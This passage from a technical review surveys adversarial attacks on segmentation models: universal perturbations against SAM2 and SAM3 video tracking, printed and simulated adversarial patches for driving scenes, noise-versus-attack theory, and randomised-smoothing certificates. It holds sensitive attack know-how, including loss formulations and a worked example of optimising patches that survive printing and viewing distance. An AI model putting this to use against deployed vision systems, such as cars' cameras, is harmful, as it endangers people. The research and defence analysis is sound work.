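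| SegPGD | 59.4 | 17.5 | 52.4 | 32.6 | 27.0 | 32.3 |
| VOSPGD | 61.2 | 19.8 | 54.5 | 35.0 | 28.1 | 33.5 |
| UAP-SAM2 | 55.4 | 23.9 | 47.4 | 30.4 | 25.5 | 29.1 |
| AUV | 8.4 | 7.1 | 7.6 | 24.6 | 19.9 | 23.5 |

The advantage is largest on DAVIS17 with mask prompts, where AUV lowers the score to 8.4 and UAP-SAM2 to 55.4. It is much smaller on MOSEv2. Objects often disappear in MOSE videos, and an empty output is correct for frames where the object is absent, which may keep the score from falling further.

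The attack was weaker at smaller budgets on DAVIS17, where the score was 12.3 at 8/255, 18.1 at 6/255 and 55.6 at 4/255. On MOSEv2, however, the score was lower at 4/255 (21.0) than at 10/255 (24.6). Every perturbation allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 10/255, so the search at 10/255 must have failed to find more damaging ones.

AUV also works without video memory. On still ADE20K images with box prompts, it lowered SAM3's mIoU from 81.4% to 15.8%, while UAP-SAM2 lowered it only to 61.9%. Much of the damage must therefore be to the image features. This is consistent with the losses, since both the stored memory and A include features of the perturbed image.

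### What happens when training covers only one stage

The best evidence that the two stages matter comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method. Shen and colleagues trained one perturbation on first frames only, another on later frames only, and a third on both, then added each to different parts of the DAVIS17 videos. They kept the model, dataset and mask prompts the same. Without an attack, J&F is 92.2.

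| Training frames | Added to first frame | Added to later frames | Added to all frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 47.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Later only | 70.1 | 13.6 | 28.9 |
| Both | 23.3 | 9.6 | 8.4 |

The perturbation trained on later frames worked well on those frames, but the score was still 70.1 when it was added only to the first frame. So a perturbation that disrupts the use of memory does much less to corrupt the memory that the prompt creates. The perturbation trained on first frames transferred better. It did more damage on later frames than on the first, though less than one trained on later frames. Training on both did the most damage in every column, and also on YouTube-VOS.

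The last two columns support the matching explanation for DistractAttack. Both perturbations trained on a single stage did less damage when Shen and colleagues added them to all frames than when they left the first frame clean. With the perturbation trained on later frames, the score rose from 13.6 to 28.9 when the first frame was also perturbed. The same happened on YouTube-VOS and the first MOSE dataset. Perturbing the first frame probably made its memory more similar to the perturbed frames that followed, which helped the model find the object again. Joint training largely removed this disadvantage.

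### How soon an attack works and how long it lasts

An average score does not show when an attack takes effect or whether the model recovers, so Shen and colleagues introduced three measures. They count only frames on which the unattacked model scores above 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they define a frame as collapsed if the attack at least halves its score.

- Latency is the position of the first collapsed frame, as a share of the counted frames.
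- Coverage is the share of counted frames that collapse.
- Delayed coverage is the same share for an attack that begins partway through the video, in these tests at frame 20.

The next table gives the results on DAVIS17. The last two rows are the AUV versions with single-stage training.

| Attack and prompt | Latency | Coverage | Delayed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAP-SAM2, mask | 52.5% | 35.9% | 43.6% |
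| AUV, mask | 5.5% | 89.2% | 88.1% |
| UAP-SAM2, point | 10.4% | 85.1% | 85.2% |
| AUV, point | 2.2% | 90.3% | 88.6% |
| AUV trained on first frames only, mask | 21.3% | 69.9% | 68.5% |
| AUV trained on later frames only, mask | 21.4% | 64.9% | 87.8% |

With mask prompts, AUV takes effect almost immediately and lasts for most of the video. UAP-SAM2 has an average latency of about 50%, but this average counts a video in which no frame collapses as 100%. The attack may therefore start about halfway through each video, or it may work at once on half of the videos and never on the rest. With point prompts, the two attacks cover similar shares of the video.

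In the delayed attack, a clean first memory does not protect SAM3 for long. The model processes 20 clean frames before the attack begins and keeps the first in memory permanently, yet 88% of the remaining counted frames collapse. Within six frames, memories of perturbed frames have replaced all the recent clean ones. Training on later frames alone gives nearly the same result, so the loss for the first frame adds almost nothing here.

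Changing how the model uses its memory did not help much. When Shen and colleagues randomly dropped 75% of the memories of recent frames from a SAM2.1 model, J&F under attack rose from 12.1 to only 18.2. Three SAM2 variants that select memories more strictly scored between 15.8 and 20.7. The attack also remained more damaging than UAP-SAM2 when a user supplied the correct mask at regular intervals, even every other frame.

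Gebremedhin and colleagues tested a longer period by fitting perturbations to the first 100 frames of ten videos and applying them unchanged up to frame 1,000. Average overlap with the object rose by 28.7% under DistractAttack and 46.1% under UAP-SAM2, so both attacks weakened with time.

They also tested two defences against their first-frame attack. They retrained part of the image encoder on adversarial examples and gave less weight to memories in which the model had low confidence. Average overlap was 0.84 without an attack and 0.08 under attack without the defences. With the defences, it was 0.13 after they refitted the attack to the defended model.

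### Why one perturbation works for different prompts

Users can mark an object with points, boxes or masks, and an attacker may not know which they will use. AUV transfers well between these prompt types. On DAVIS17, an AUV perturbation trained with points reduced J&F to 17.7 with masks and 11.2 with boxes. UAP-SAM2, also trained with points, reduced it to 55.4 with masks and 47.4 with boxes.

Shen and colleagues explain this by comparing the model's internal features for the same object under different prompts. On DAVIS17, the cosine similarity between decoder features was 0.78 for mask and point prompts and 0.68 for mask and box prompts. The similarity between stored memories was 0.98 for mask and point prompts and above 0.99 for mask and box prompts. Results on three other datasets were similar. An attack on the decoder's output may therefore work only for certain prompts, while an attack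 on memory affects features that are nearly the same across prompts.

This explanation is reasonable, but the similarities may overstate how closely the memories match in what they store about the object. Each memory also contains features of the image, which are the same for every prompt, so two memories of one frame could be very similar even if their masks differed. Comparing them with a memory made from the same frame with an empty mask would show how much of the similarity comes from the object.

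AUV also worked with phrases, which SAM3 processes in its detector. On one set of videos, it lowered a combined score for detection and tracking from 60.7 to 8.5. The detection part fell from 44.7 to 1.2, but the part that measures whether SAM3 keeps following the same object fell only from 83.2 to 64.3. With phrases, then, the attack mostly prevents SAM3 from finding objects.

### AdvPCS: attacking the detector and the tracker

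In September 2026, two months before AUV, Zhou and colleagues attacked SAM3's detector directly with AdvPCS. In their earlier tests with three older attacks, segmentation scores fell along with the detector's confidence that the object was present. AdvPCS pushes this confidence towards 1%, for the whole image and for individual candidates. It does this for phrase, point and box prompts together, and gives boxes five times the weight in the candidate loss because they are the hardest to attack. Another term keeps the candidate scores for the three prompt types close together, so that the perturbation doesn't specialise in one of them.

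For video, AdvPCS adds a loss on the way that memory changes between frames. Let Δo be the change in the object pointer from one frame to the next and Δm the change in the memory features. The attack minimises

cos(Δo_attacked, Δo_clean) + cos(Δm_attacked, Δm_clean)

The attack is designed to move the pointer in a different direction from the one it would normally take as the object turns. UAP-SAM2 compares perturbed frames with each other, whereas AdvPCS compares the attacked video with the clean one. Removing this term weakened the attack.

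At a perturbation budget of 10/255, AdvPCS lowered SAM3's mIoU on videos with phrase prompts from 68.5% to 0.0%. UAP-SAM2, an older attack refitted in the same way, lowered it to 1.2%, so it also made the model fail almost completely. Across all seven combinations of prompt type and video dataset, mIoU averaged 18.3% under AdvPCS and 29.8% under UAP-SAM2.

Box prompts were the exception. AdvPCS lowered mIoU from 88.1% to 41.1% on DAVIS videos, whereas mIoU on still frames from DAVIS fell to 4.0%. Memory may have helped SAM3 keep track of the object, but the comparison can't establish this because Zhou and colleagues fitted separate perturbations for video and still images.

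AUV, which focuses on memory, reduced J&F to 7.6 on DAVIS with boxes. This suggests that the tracker is no safer than the detector once an attack is designed for it. But besides using different losses, AdvPCS was trained on 100 short clips of phrase-labelled video, while AUV was trained on the much larger YouTube-VOS training set. Neither paper compares the two attacks directly.

### Access, digital overlays and baselines

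All of these attacks compute gradients through the target model, which requires access to its weights. Anyone can download SAM2's weights, but Shen and colleagues acknowledge that AUV can't be fitted to a model without such access. They made perturbations separately for each of the older memory-based models they attacked. J&F on DAVIS17 fell from over 86 to 24.0 for XMem and 18.3 for Cutie.

Evidence of transfer between video models is more limited. Gebremedhin and colleagues found that perturbations transferred between SAM2.1 and four variants with little loss of effect. All five models use the same trained weights and differ mainly in how they manage memory, so this is an easier test than transfer between separately trained networks. The perturbations also transferred between the four sizes of SAM2.1.

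The experiments add the perturbation digitally to the frames just before the model processes them. An attacker would therefore need control of the video stream and, for a live camera, would have to insert the pattern in real time. AUV remained effective after moderate blurring and frame removal, but none of the four studies tests video compression, which could alter such small changes.

The researchers also ran the rival attacks themselves, and adapting an attack to a new task can weaken it. VOSPGD originally used a separate perturbation for the first frame of each video, and in that form it lowered SAM2.1 to 19.4 on DAVIS at 4/255. When it was adapted to apply a universal perturbation to every frame, SAM3 still scored 61.2, even at 10/255. Because the task changed as well as the model, the second score is not a fair measure of what VOSPGD can do.

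The UAP-SAM2 baseline looks more reliable. With point prompts on DAVIS videos, SAM3 scored 23.9 in J&F under Shen and colleagues' version of the attack, and the original UAP-SAM2 paper had reported an mIoU of 24.2% with different training data. However, AUV's largest advantage was with mask prompts, for which the UAP-SAM2 paper reports no results.

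## Patches in simulated and real scenes

An attacker needs control of the digital image to perturb all of it. Without that access, an attacker can place an adversarial patch in the scene, which is a patterned object such as a poster on a billboard. The patch moves with the scene, unlike a universal perturbation, which stays at the same pixel positions. It has no budget ε, so it can use any colour a printer can produce.

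The pattern is printed, lit by the scene and captured by a camera before it reaches the network. According to *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2022), the printer shifts the colours, the devices add noise, and the scene may shade, rotate, bend or partly hide the pattern.

A patch also covers fewer pixels when it is farther from the camera. If a camera has a 90-degree field of view and produces images 2,048 pixels wide, an object facing the camera spans 1,024 · w/d pixels, where w is the object's width and d its distance. A billboard 7.5 metres wide spans 384 pixels at 20 metres and 192 at 40 metres. A poster 2 metres wide spans about 102 and 51 pixels at those distances.

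### Expectation over transformation

To make a patch survive these changes, attackers simulate them during the optimisation. This method is called expectation over transformation (EOT). Sharma, Bian and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Patch Attacks and Defences in Vision-Based Tasks*, describe it with an operator A that transforms the patch and pastes it into an image. For an untargeted attack on segmentation, the objective is

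maximise over δ: E_(x, t, l) [ L(f(A(δ, x, t, l)), y) ], subject to δ within [0, 1]

where δ is now the patch itself, x is a random training image, t a random change of size or lighting, and l a random location. E is the average over all of these. The attacker can't compute the full average, so each step uses a sample:

δ ← clip { δ + α · average of ∇_δ L over the sampled views }

The attacker has to backpropagate the gradient through the network and then through the transformation. Suppose one colour value in the patch is 0.6 and the attacker samples three views.

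- In a near view, the value fills two image pixels, where the loss has gradients of 0.3 and 0.1. The contribution is 0.4.
- In a distant view, one image pixel is the average of four patch pixels. The gradient there is −0.4, and each patch pixel gets a quarter of it, or −0.1.
- In a shaded view, the light halves the brightness, so a gradient of 0.2 becomes 0.1.

The average is about 0.13, and a step size of 0.5 raises the value to 0.67. A lower value would have worked better in the distant view, so the patch is a compromise between conditions.

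An attacker could also vary only the background, for example by cropping and flipping the street images, and paste in the same patch each time. This prepares the patch for different streets, but the search doesn't include smaller, darker or noisier versions of the pattern, a decisive omission when the patch is used outside the digital image.

### Pasted patches on Cityscapes

Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2022), tested patches in three increasingly realistic settings: pasted into Cityscapes images, on billboards in a simulator, and on a printed poster. Their loss ignores the pixels under the patch and divides the others into those the network still labels correctly and those it already gets wrong. The attack follows the combined gradient

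γ · g_correct / ‖g_correct‖₂ + (1 − γ) · g_wrong / ‖g_wrong‖₂

where g_correct and g_wrong are the cross-entropy gradients of the two groups, and γ is the share of pixels that are still correct. At γ = 0.8, the correct pixels have four times the weight of the wrong ones. Unlike in SegPGD, both gradients have length 1 before the weighting, so the weights take full effect. With EOT, this loss levelled off after about 25 passes through the training images, whereas ordinary cross-entropy was still improving slowly after 200.

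Nesti and colleagues fitted each patch to 250 training images, with and without EOT. With EOT, they varied the patch's size between 80% and 120% of the original, shifted it by up to half its width or height, and added noise. Without it, they always pasted the patch unchanged in the centre, so only the background varied.

In a follow-up study, *On the Real-World Adversarial Robustness of Real-Time Semantic Segmentation Models*, Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022) scored only the pixels outside the patch. The table gives mIoU from both studies for patches of 300 × 600 pixels, or 8.6% of the image. The first four columns of scores come from Nesti and colleagues, and the last two from Rossolini and colleagues, who did not include PSPNet.

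| Network | No patch | Random | With EOT | Without EOT | Random, outside only | With EOT, outside only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICNet | 78% | 60% | 38% | 28% | 75% | 43% |
| BiSeNet | 69% | 54% | 19% | 5% | 65% | 22% |
| DDRNet | 78% | 65% | 45% | 9% | 76% | 53% |
| PSPNet | 79% | 67% | 1% | 0% | – | – |

In the first study, a random patch lowered ICNet's score by 18 points overall but by only 3 points outside the patch, so most of the drop seems to come from the pixels the patch covers. The optimised patch lowered the score outside the patch by another 32 points, which is a better measure of the adversarial effect.

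Splitting the same area between two patches strengthened the attack on ICNet and DDRNet, whose scores outside the patches fell to 21% and 35%. Two random patches also lowered scores slightly more than one did, but this explains only a small part of the difference.

### Billboards in the CARLA simulator

CARLA is a driving simulator that supplies the exact position and orientation of the camera and of every surface. Nesti and colleagues used this information for a "scene-specific" attack, which replaces EOT's random placement with the correct perspective for each training image. A point on the billboard maps to the image by

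p_image ∝ K · T_(world→camera) · T_(billboard→world) · p_billboard

The two T matrices rotate and shift the point from the billboard's coordinates into the camera's, and K contains the focal length. Dividing the result by its depth gives the pixel position.

The attack still varies brightness, contrast and noise at random. It also penalises large differences between neighbouring patch pixels, because printers and cameras blur fine detail. The supplementary material to Nesti (2022) describes this smoothness term as crucial for real scenes. A second term, which favours printable colours, proved unnecessary and had a weight of zero in the experiments.

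The same document reports that a patch works less well if it has too many or too few pixels. It works best when one patch pixel appears about as large as one image pixel. With the camera from the earlier example, this happens at about 26 metres for a 7.5-metre patch that is 300 pixels wide.

Nesti and colleagues placed billboards at three locations in a simulated town and fitted each patch to 150 images of one location. They then attached the 3.75 × 7.5 metre patch to the billboard inside the simulator and rendered 100 new images, so the simulator produced the perspective and lighting. This table gives the mIoU.

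| Scene and network | Random | Without EOT | With EOT | Scene-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, ICNet | 51% | 51% | 49% | 48% |
| 1, BiSeNet | 44% | 42% | 36% | 31% |
| 1, DDRNet | 51% | 50% | 46% | 46% |
| 2, ICNet | 64% | 64% | 61% | 61% |
| 2, BiSeNet | 60% | 60% | 58% | 58% |
| 2, DDRNet | 62% | 62% | 52% | 49% |
| 3, ICNet | 63% | 63% | 59% | 59% |
| 3, BiSeNet | 47% | 46% | 46% | 45% |
| 3, DDRNet | 65% | 65% | 58% | 59% |

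Patches trained without EOT were the most damaging on Cityscapes, but on the simulated billboards they were barely more harmful than a random pattern. Their training had varied only the background, so they lost most of their effect when the viewpoint and lighting changed.

At the precision of the published mIoU, the scene-specific attack was stronger than EOT in four of the nine combinations, by at most 5 points, tied in four and weaker in one, although Nesti and colleagues write that it beat EOT in almost all of them. Compared with a random patch, it lowered mIoU by 2 to 13 points, much less than the pasted patches did on Cityscapes.

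These scores are for networks that Nesti and colleagues had to fine-tune on CARLA's images, which look different enough from Cityscapes to require it. They also kept the weather fixed. The patches lost nearly all their effect on networks other than the ones they were made for, as Shekhar's patches later did. *Adversarial Manhole* (2024), a later study in simulation, disguises patches as manhole covers and attacks depth estimation and segmentation together.

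### A poster and a cylinder

For the physical test, Nesti and colleagues recorded 1,000 images from a car in their own city and used EOT to optimize a patch against ICNet. The images had no ground-truth labels, so the attack used ICNet's output on the clean images instead. They printed the patch as a 1 × 2 metre poster and photographed it outdoors, along with a random pattern of the same size.

In the example images, the optimised poster changed a large area of the class map and the random one did not. Distant parts of the scene stayed intact. The effect grew as the car approached, as long as the whole poster was in view. The trial had no labels, so it produced no mIoU and its evidence consists of pictures.

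The poster had only a weak effect, but it was smaller than many legal billboards, and a larger one could well do more damage. At the same distance, it covers about a fourteenth of the area of the patches in CARLA. Nesti and colleagues conclude that the practical relevance of such attacks is questionable, but they also describe the poster as a possible threat to real systems.

Kontár and Horváth (2022) also tested a patch on a physical object in *On the Feasibility and Generality of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks*. They trained a small network on rendered scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, then optimised a patch to make it label a cylinder as a cube. The training images varied in viewpoint, distance and lighting, and they averaged neighbouring patch pixels so that the pattern did not depend on fine detail. When they printed the patch and stuck it on a real cylinder, the network labelled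 the cylinder as a cube.

They show one example, give no success rate, and write that the question needs more samples. They compare the patched cylinder only with the bare one. A random sticker might also have disturbed the network, though it would be less likely to produce the intended class. The patch lay on the object it was meant to disguise, so the test gives little evidence about whether a patch can disrupt the segmentation of distant parts of the scene.

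### How far the damage spreads

Rossolini and colleagues also found that damage often stays near the patch, but most of their patches had to work on many images. When they fitted a pair of patches to a single Cityscapes image to turn road into sidewalk, the IoU of road fell from 97% to 0% on DDRNet and from 96% to 7% on BiSeNet, averaged over 100 attacks. Road covers much of a street scene, so these patches evidently changed predictions far from where they were placed. On ICNet, the IoU fell only from 96% to 81%. The damage from reusable patches therefore stays local partly because each patch has to work on many images.

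*IPatch* (Mirsky, 2021) targets a region away from the patch. The attacker chooses a place and a class, such as pavement in the middle of the road, and the loss is computed only over the pixels there. To make a patch reusable, the attack averages over images, patch positions and sizes, as in EOT. It starts with a narrow range of positions and gradually widens it, because some searches failed when they began with the full range.

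The journal version, *IPatch* (2023), counts an attack as successful if the network assigns the chosen class to at least 80% of the target region. On single CamVid images of 480 × 360 pixels, nearly all attacks succeeded with patches 100 pixels wide. The average success rate across four classes reached 93% on the most vulnerable network. For some classes, patches were harder to reuse on new images. With "building", the success rate was 65% for patches fitted to single images and 25% for a patch applied to unseen ones.

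However, Mirsky let the patch's colour values go outside the valid range because he wanted to study how far its influence could extend. Such a patch may contain values darker than black or brighter than white, which no printer can reproduce. The experiments therefore show that a network's output can depend strongly on a distant region, but not that an attacker could exploit this with a printed patch.

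The small effective receptive fields of convolutional networks would explain why damage often stays near the patch. Attention removes this limit on distance. If a position weighs 1,000 others equally, each has a weight of 0.1%. If a patch at one of them raises its own attention score by 10, its weight becomes e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + 999), or about 96%, and the position receives little from the others.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation in *Towards Robust Semantic Segmentation against Patch-based Attack via Attention Refinement* by placing a digital patch of 150 × 150 pixels in the lower right corner of ADE20K images. The attacker tried to make the network output a false class map for the whole image, either one with every class replaced or one with stripes. The scores are the mIoU between the network's output and that false map, so a higher score means a more successful attack.

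| Network and backbone | Attention | Replaced classes | Stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UPerNet, ConvNeXt | None | 5.9% | 4.7% |
| FPN, PoolFormer | None | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| SeMask, Swin | Local | 29.3% | 26.1% |
| Nonlocal, ResNet-50 | Global | 40.4% | 38.7% |
| Segmenter, ViT | Global | 74.6% | 64.2% |

The second and fourth rows are the most informative because they suggest that attention itself, rather than some other feature of transformers, makes a network vulnerable to the patch. PoolFormer, which is built like a transformer but uses pooling instead of attention, resisted the patch. Nonlocal, which adds global attention to a convolutional backbone, was vulnerable. Yuan and colleagues also capped the attention weights and ignored some positions at random, which reduced the attack's success. The networks differ in other ways too, so the size of attention's effect is uncertain.

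Pooling, like attention, can spread a patch's effect across the image. PSPNet pools features over large regions, and Nesti's patches ruined its output completely. Yet *IPatch* found PSPNet the least susceptible of the architectures it tested. The two attacks have different aims, which may explain the conflict. Pooled features are coarse, so corrupting them could cause errors everywhere without giving the attacker precise control over one place.

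Kontár and Horváth make a related distinction between damaging a segmentation and controlling it. In one Cityscapes example, a patch of 2 × 2 pixels changed the class of 7,461 pixels. But a patch that size has only 12 colour values with 256 levels each, which allows about 10²⁹ different patches. With 19 classes, a region of 10 × 10 pixels has about 10¹²⁸ possible class maps, so the patch can't produce most of them. By counting the linear pieces of the function that the network computes, they argue more generally that the area a patch can control freely is much smaller than its receptive field. They acknowledge that patches can still do harm, because an attacker needs only one damaging map.

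Members of Nesti's group have since extended the study of spatial reach to natural corruptions in *Benchmarking the spatial robustness of DNNs via natural and adversarial localized corruptions* (2026).

### Why a few filmed scenes can't give a failure rate

A simulator lets the tester repeat a drive with an optimised patch, a random patch and no patch, keeping the traffic, light and camera path the same. It also supplies a correct label for every pixel. A physical trial includes effects that the simulator omits or gets wrong, such as the printer's colours, reflections, changing daylight and the camera's own processing, but the tester cannot repeat the drive exactly and usually has no label for every pixel.

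A physical trial can prove that an attack is possible, but estimating a failure rate requires a representative sample from a defined set of cases, such as all drives past a poster in a given city. Nesti and colleagues had to look for a street corner where the network already worked well and few vehicles passed. That was sensible for a demonstration, but such corners may not be typical.

Counting frames also overstates the amount of evidence. Ten seconds of video at 30 frames per second contain 300 frames, but they all show the same poster, street and lighting. Mirsky's patches succeeded on 11–37% of images when he applied them to other networks. He infers that they would probably fool a passing car's camera, since it records 30 frames per second, but this follows only if the frames are independent.

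In CARLA, the effect of the scene-specific patch depended heavily on location. The patch lowered BiSeNet's mIoU by 13 points at the first billboard and by 2 points at each of the others. A team that tested only one billboard could therefore have reported that the patch was a serious threat or that it was almost harmless.

Even with independent scenes, small samples leave the success rate uncertain. If a patch succeeds in ten scenes out of ten, the true success rate could be as low as 74% at 95% confidence. After a single success, such as the one cylinder that Kontár and Horváth show, it could be as low as 5%. To measure a rate, testers would have to choose places and times at random, define failure in advance, and count each drive as one trial. As a control, they would also need to test random posters of the same size at the same places.

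## Random noise as a comparison: theory and controls

Random changes did far less damage than optimised perturbations in most of the experiments described so far. A simple linear model explains much of this gap.

### Why random changes cancel out

Let s be the margin of one output pixel, meaning the logit of its correct class minus the highest other logit. Suppose that, for small changes, the margin depends linearly on the n colour values in the pixel's receptive field:

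s(x + δ) = s(x) + Σ_i w_i δ_i

An attacker who can change each value by at most ε does the most harm with δ_i = −ε · sign(w_i), which makes every term negative. The margin then falls by

ε · Σ_i |w_i| = ε‖w‖₁

If coin flips decide the signs instead, each term is equally likely to be positive or negative. It averages zero and has a variance of ε²w_i². The variances of independent terms add up, so the typical shift (one standard deviation) is

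ε · √(Σ_i w_i²) = ε‖w‖₂

If all the weights have the same size, the ratio of the two shifts is n/√n = √n. For example, a region of 101 × 101 pixels with three colours has 30,603 values, which gives a ratio of about 175. Random signs would need a budget of about 175/255 to produce a typical shift as large as that of an attack at 1/255.

Equal weights are the best case for the attacker. A stack of 50 layers of 3×3 filters has a receptive field 101 pixels wide, but by the formula of Luo and colleagues, influence within that field follows a Gaussian with a standard deviation of only 5.8 pixels. If the sizes of the weights follow the same Gaussian, the ratio drops to about 35.

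### One perturbation for many pixels

A segmentation attack also has to use the same perturbation against many output pixels. Suppose that 100 output pixels depend on the same 30,603 colour values, with weights of equal size but independent random signs. To lower the sum of the margins, the attacker moves each colour value in the direction that lowers the margin for most of the pixels.

The majority is usually small. The sum of K random signs has an average absolute value of about √(2K/π), or 8 for K = 100, so a typical split is 54 to 46. Each pixel therefore gets only about 8% of the shift it would get from an attack of its own, and the ratio falls from 175 to about 14. In general, it is

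√(2n / (πK))

The individual shifts vary by about one typical random shift, so practically all 100 margins still fall.

This derivation assumes that the margins are linear over the whole budget, that the attacker gives every pixel equal weight, and that no colour value reaches black or white. Its most important assumption is that the signs are independent. In a large image, each colour value lies in the receptive fields of K = 101 × 101 = 10,201 output pixels. The ratio is then only 1.4, so an attack on the whole image would barely do better than noise. Real attacks do far better, which suggests that many neighbouring pixels respond to a colour change in the same direction. This is plausible because neighbouring pixels share most of their features and often their class.

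### Random and semi-random noise

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, extended the comparison to image classifiers with curved decision boundaries. They measured perturbation size in the l2 norm. In that norm, random noise must be about √d times as large as an adversarial perturbation to change a linear classifier's output, regardless of the weights, where d is the number of input values.

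They also studied semi-random noise, an intermediate case in which chance picks m directions and the attacker combines them freely. If r* is the smallest perturbation that changes the label, the smallest semi-random one has a length of about

√(d/m) · ‖r*‖₂

In the linear case, the attacker can use only the part of w that lies within the m chosen directions. On average, this part has a fraction m/d of the squared length of w, so the perturbation must be √(d/m) times as long as r*. With 1% of the dimensions, it is only 10 times as long and may still be invisible. An attacker needs control of only a small part of the input space to do much better than random noise.

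The proof covers curved boundaries only if they are nearly flat. At m = d/100, a ball with a radius at least 500 times the length of r* must fit against every point of the boundary, on either side, without crossing it. Fawzi and colleagues could not fully measure this, so they looked at two-dimensional slices. They then tested the formula on four networks, with 1,000 images each and a new random subspace for every image. At m = d/100, where the formula predicts a factor of 10, the average was between 10.4 and 11.0. For purely random noise, they showed only one example image, with a predicted factor of about 400.

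*Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) derives the same √d scaling for linear classifiers with random weights under other kinds of noise, including uniform noise within an l-infinity budget. Experiments in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) show that adversarial examples become easier to construct as the number of input values grows. The paper leaves open whether high-dimensional geometry or network architecture causes this.

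### What errors in noise reveal

Conversely, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that if a classifier makes errors in random noise, we must expect adversarial errors nearby.

Suppose that the boundary is flat and lies at a distance r from the image, and that Gaussian noise changes each value with standard deviation σ. Only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary matters, and this part is an ordinary one-dimensional Gaussian. The error rate is therefore μ = Φ(−r/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Solving for the distance gives

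r = −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the distance r to the nearest error is 0.23. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the noise has a typical length of 0.1 · √3072 = 5.54. The nearest error is therefore about 24 times closer to the clean image than a typical noisy image is.

For several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, Ford and colleagues found the noise level that caused 1% errors on each image and compared it with the distance to the nearest error PGD could find. Most images were close to the formula's prediction. In one ImageNet example, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies as a miniature poodle. The formula predicted that the nearest such error was at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack found a different wrong class at only 0.024, so the errors found with noise aren't always the nearest ones.

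They also used a theorem that requires no assumption about the network. For any classifier with an error rate μ below one half, the median distance from a *noisy* image to the nearest error is at most −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ). At σ = 0.1, a median distance of 0.5 would require an error rate below 3 in 10 million. The theorem doesn't limit the distance from the clean image to the nearest error.

Fawzi's and Ford's results are compatible because they concern noise of different sizes. In the CIFAR-10 example, noise of length 0.23, the same length as the adversarial perturbation, would practically never cause an error. Noise of length 5.54 causes errors 1% of the time, and noise of length 12.9 would cause them 16% of the time. High accuracy under noise of the attack's size is therefore very weak evidence of robustness. Even rare errors under much larger noise suggest that a small adversarial perturbation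 could cause an error too.

For segmentation, the same reasoning applies to each output pixel separately. If a pixel's predicted class changes in 1% of noisy copies of an image, a small perturbation can probably change it too. But other pixels may need perturbations in other directions, so this doesn't imply that one small perturbation can change them all.

### Randomised smoothing

Noise can also help to prove that small perturbations are harmless. Randomised smoothing replaces a network with a smoothed version, which outputs the class that the original network gives most often to copies of the image with added Gaussian noise. If that class has probability p, the smoothed label can't change under any perturbation with an l2 norm below

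R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, R is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32.

A perturbation shifts all the noisy copies together, which can lower p. The worst case is a flat boundary at right angles to the perturbation, where p falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ). In the example, a perturbation of length 0.1 leaves p at 81% or more. p can fall to 50%, where another class could win, only when the length reaches 0.32. This is the same formula as Ford's with an error rate of 10%, but Ford estimates how close the original network is to an error, while smoothing guarantees the smoothed network's label.

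*Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021) adapted the method to segmentation. A single radius for the whole image could be no larger than that of its least stable pixel. The paper's algorithm, SegCertify, therefore abstains on a pixel unless it can establish that p exceeds a threshold τ. The remaining pixels share the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(τ), which is 0.17 for σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75.

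The true p is unknown, so SegCertify estimates it by sampling:

1. It segments 10 noisy copies and takes the most frequent class at each pixel as a guess.
2. It segments 100 new copies and counts how often each guess recurs. Reusing the first 10 would bias the count towards the guess.
3. For each pixel, it tests whether the count is too high to be plausible if p were τ or less.
4. It corrects for the number of tests and abstains wherever the corrected test fails.

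A full Cityscapes image has about 2.1 million pixels, so if each test had a 0.1% chance of wrongly certifying a pixel, an image could contain about 2,100 unjustified labels. To guard against this, the Bonferroni correction divides the 0.1% by the number of pixels. At τ = 0.75, a pixel tested alone would pass if 89 of the 100 copies agreed, but with the correction it needs 98.

SegCertify uses the Holm correction, which is slightly less strict. It starts with the clearest pixels and divides the 0.1% only by the number of pixels left to test. Once 90% of the pixels have passed, 97 agreeing copies are enough. Both corrections guarantee with 99.9% confidence that every certified label in the image is justified. At τ = 0.95, even 100 unanimous copies would not be enough, so Fischer and colleagues used 500.

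The table gives their results for 100 images from each dataset. They ran an HRNet, trained on noisy images, at a quarter of the full width and height. Pascal Context is a more varied dataset with 59 classes in this test.

| σ | τ | Radius | Cityscapes accuracy | Cityscapes abstentions | Pascal Context accuracy | Pascal Context abstentions | Time, Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.17 | 84% | 7% | 33% | 13% | 70 s |
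| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.34 | 82% | 13% | 23% | 27% | 71 s |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 83% | 11% | 29% | 30% | 229 s |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 77% | 20% | 10% | 61% | 230 s |

An ordinary HRNet scores 93% on Cityscapes and 59% on Pascal Context at this scale. Most of the loss on Pascal Context comes from training on noise, which by itself lowers accuracy to 33%.

These radii are much smaller than the usual attack budgets. If colour values run from 0 to 1, changing every value in a full Cityscapes image by 8/255 gives an l2 norm of about 79, over 450 times the radius of 0.17. The certificates therefore can't confirm the robustness that PIR-AT networks appear to have at 8/255.

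### Fewer abstentions and faster certificates

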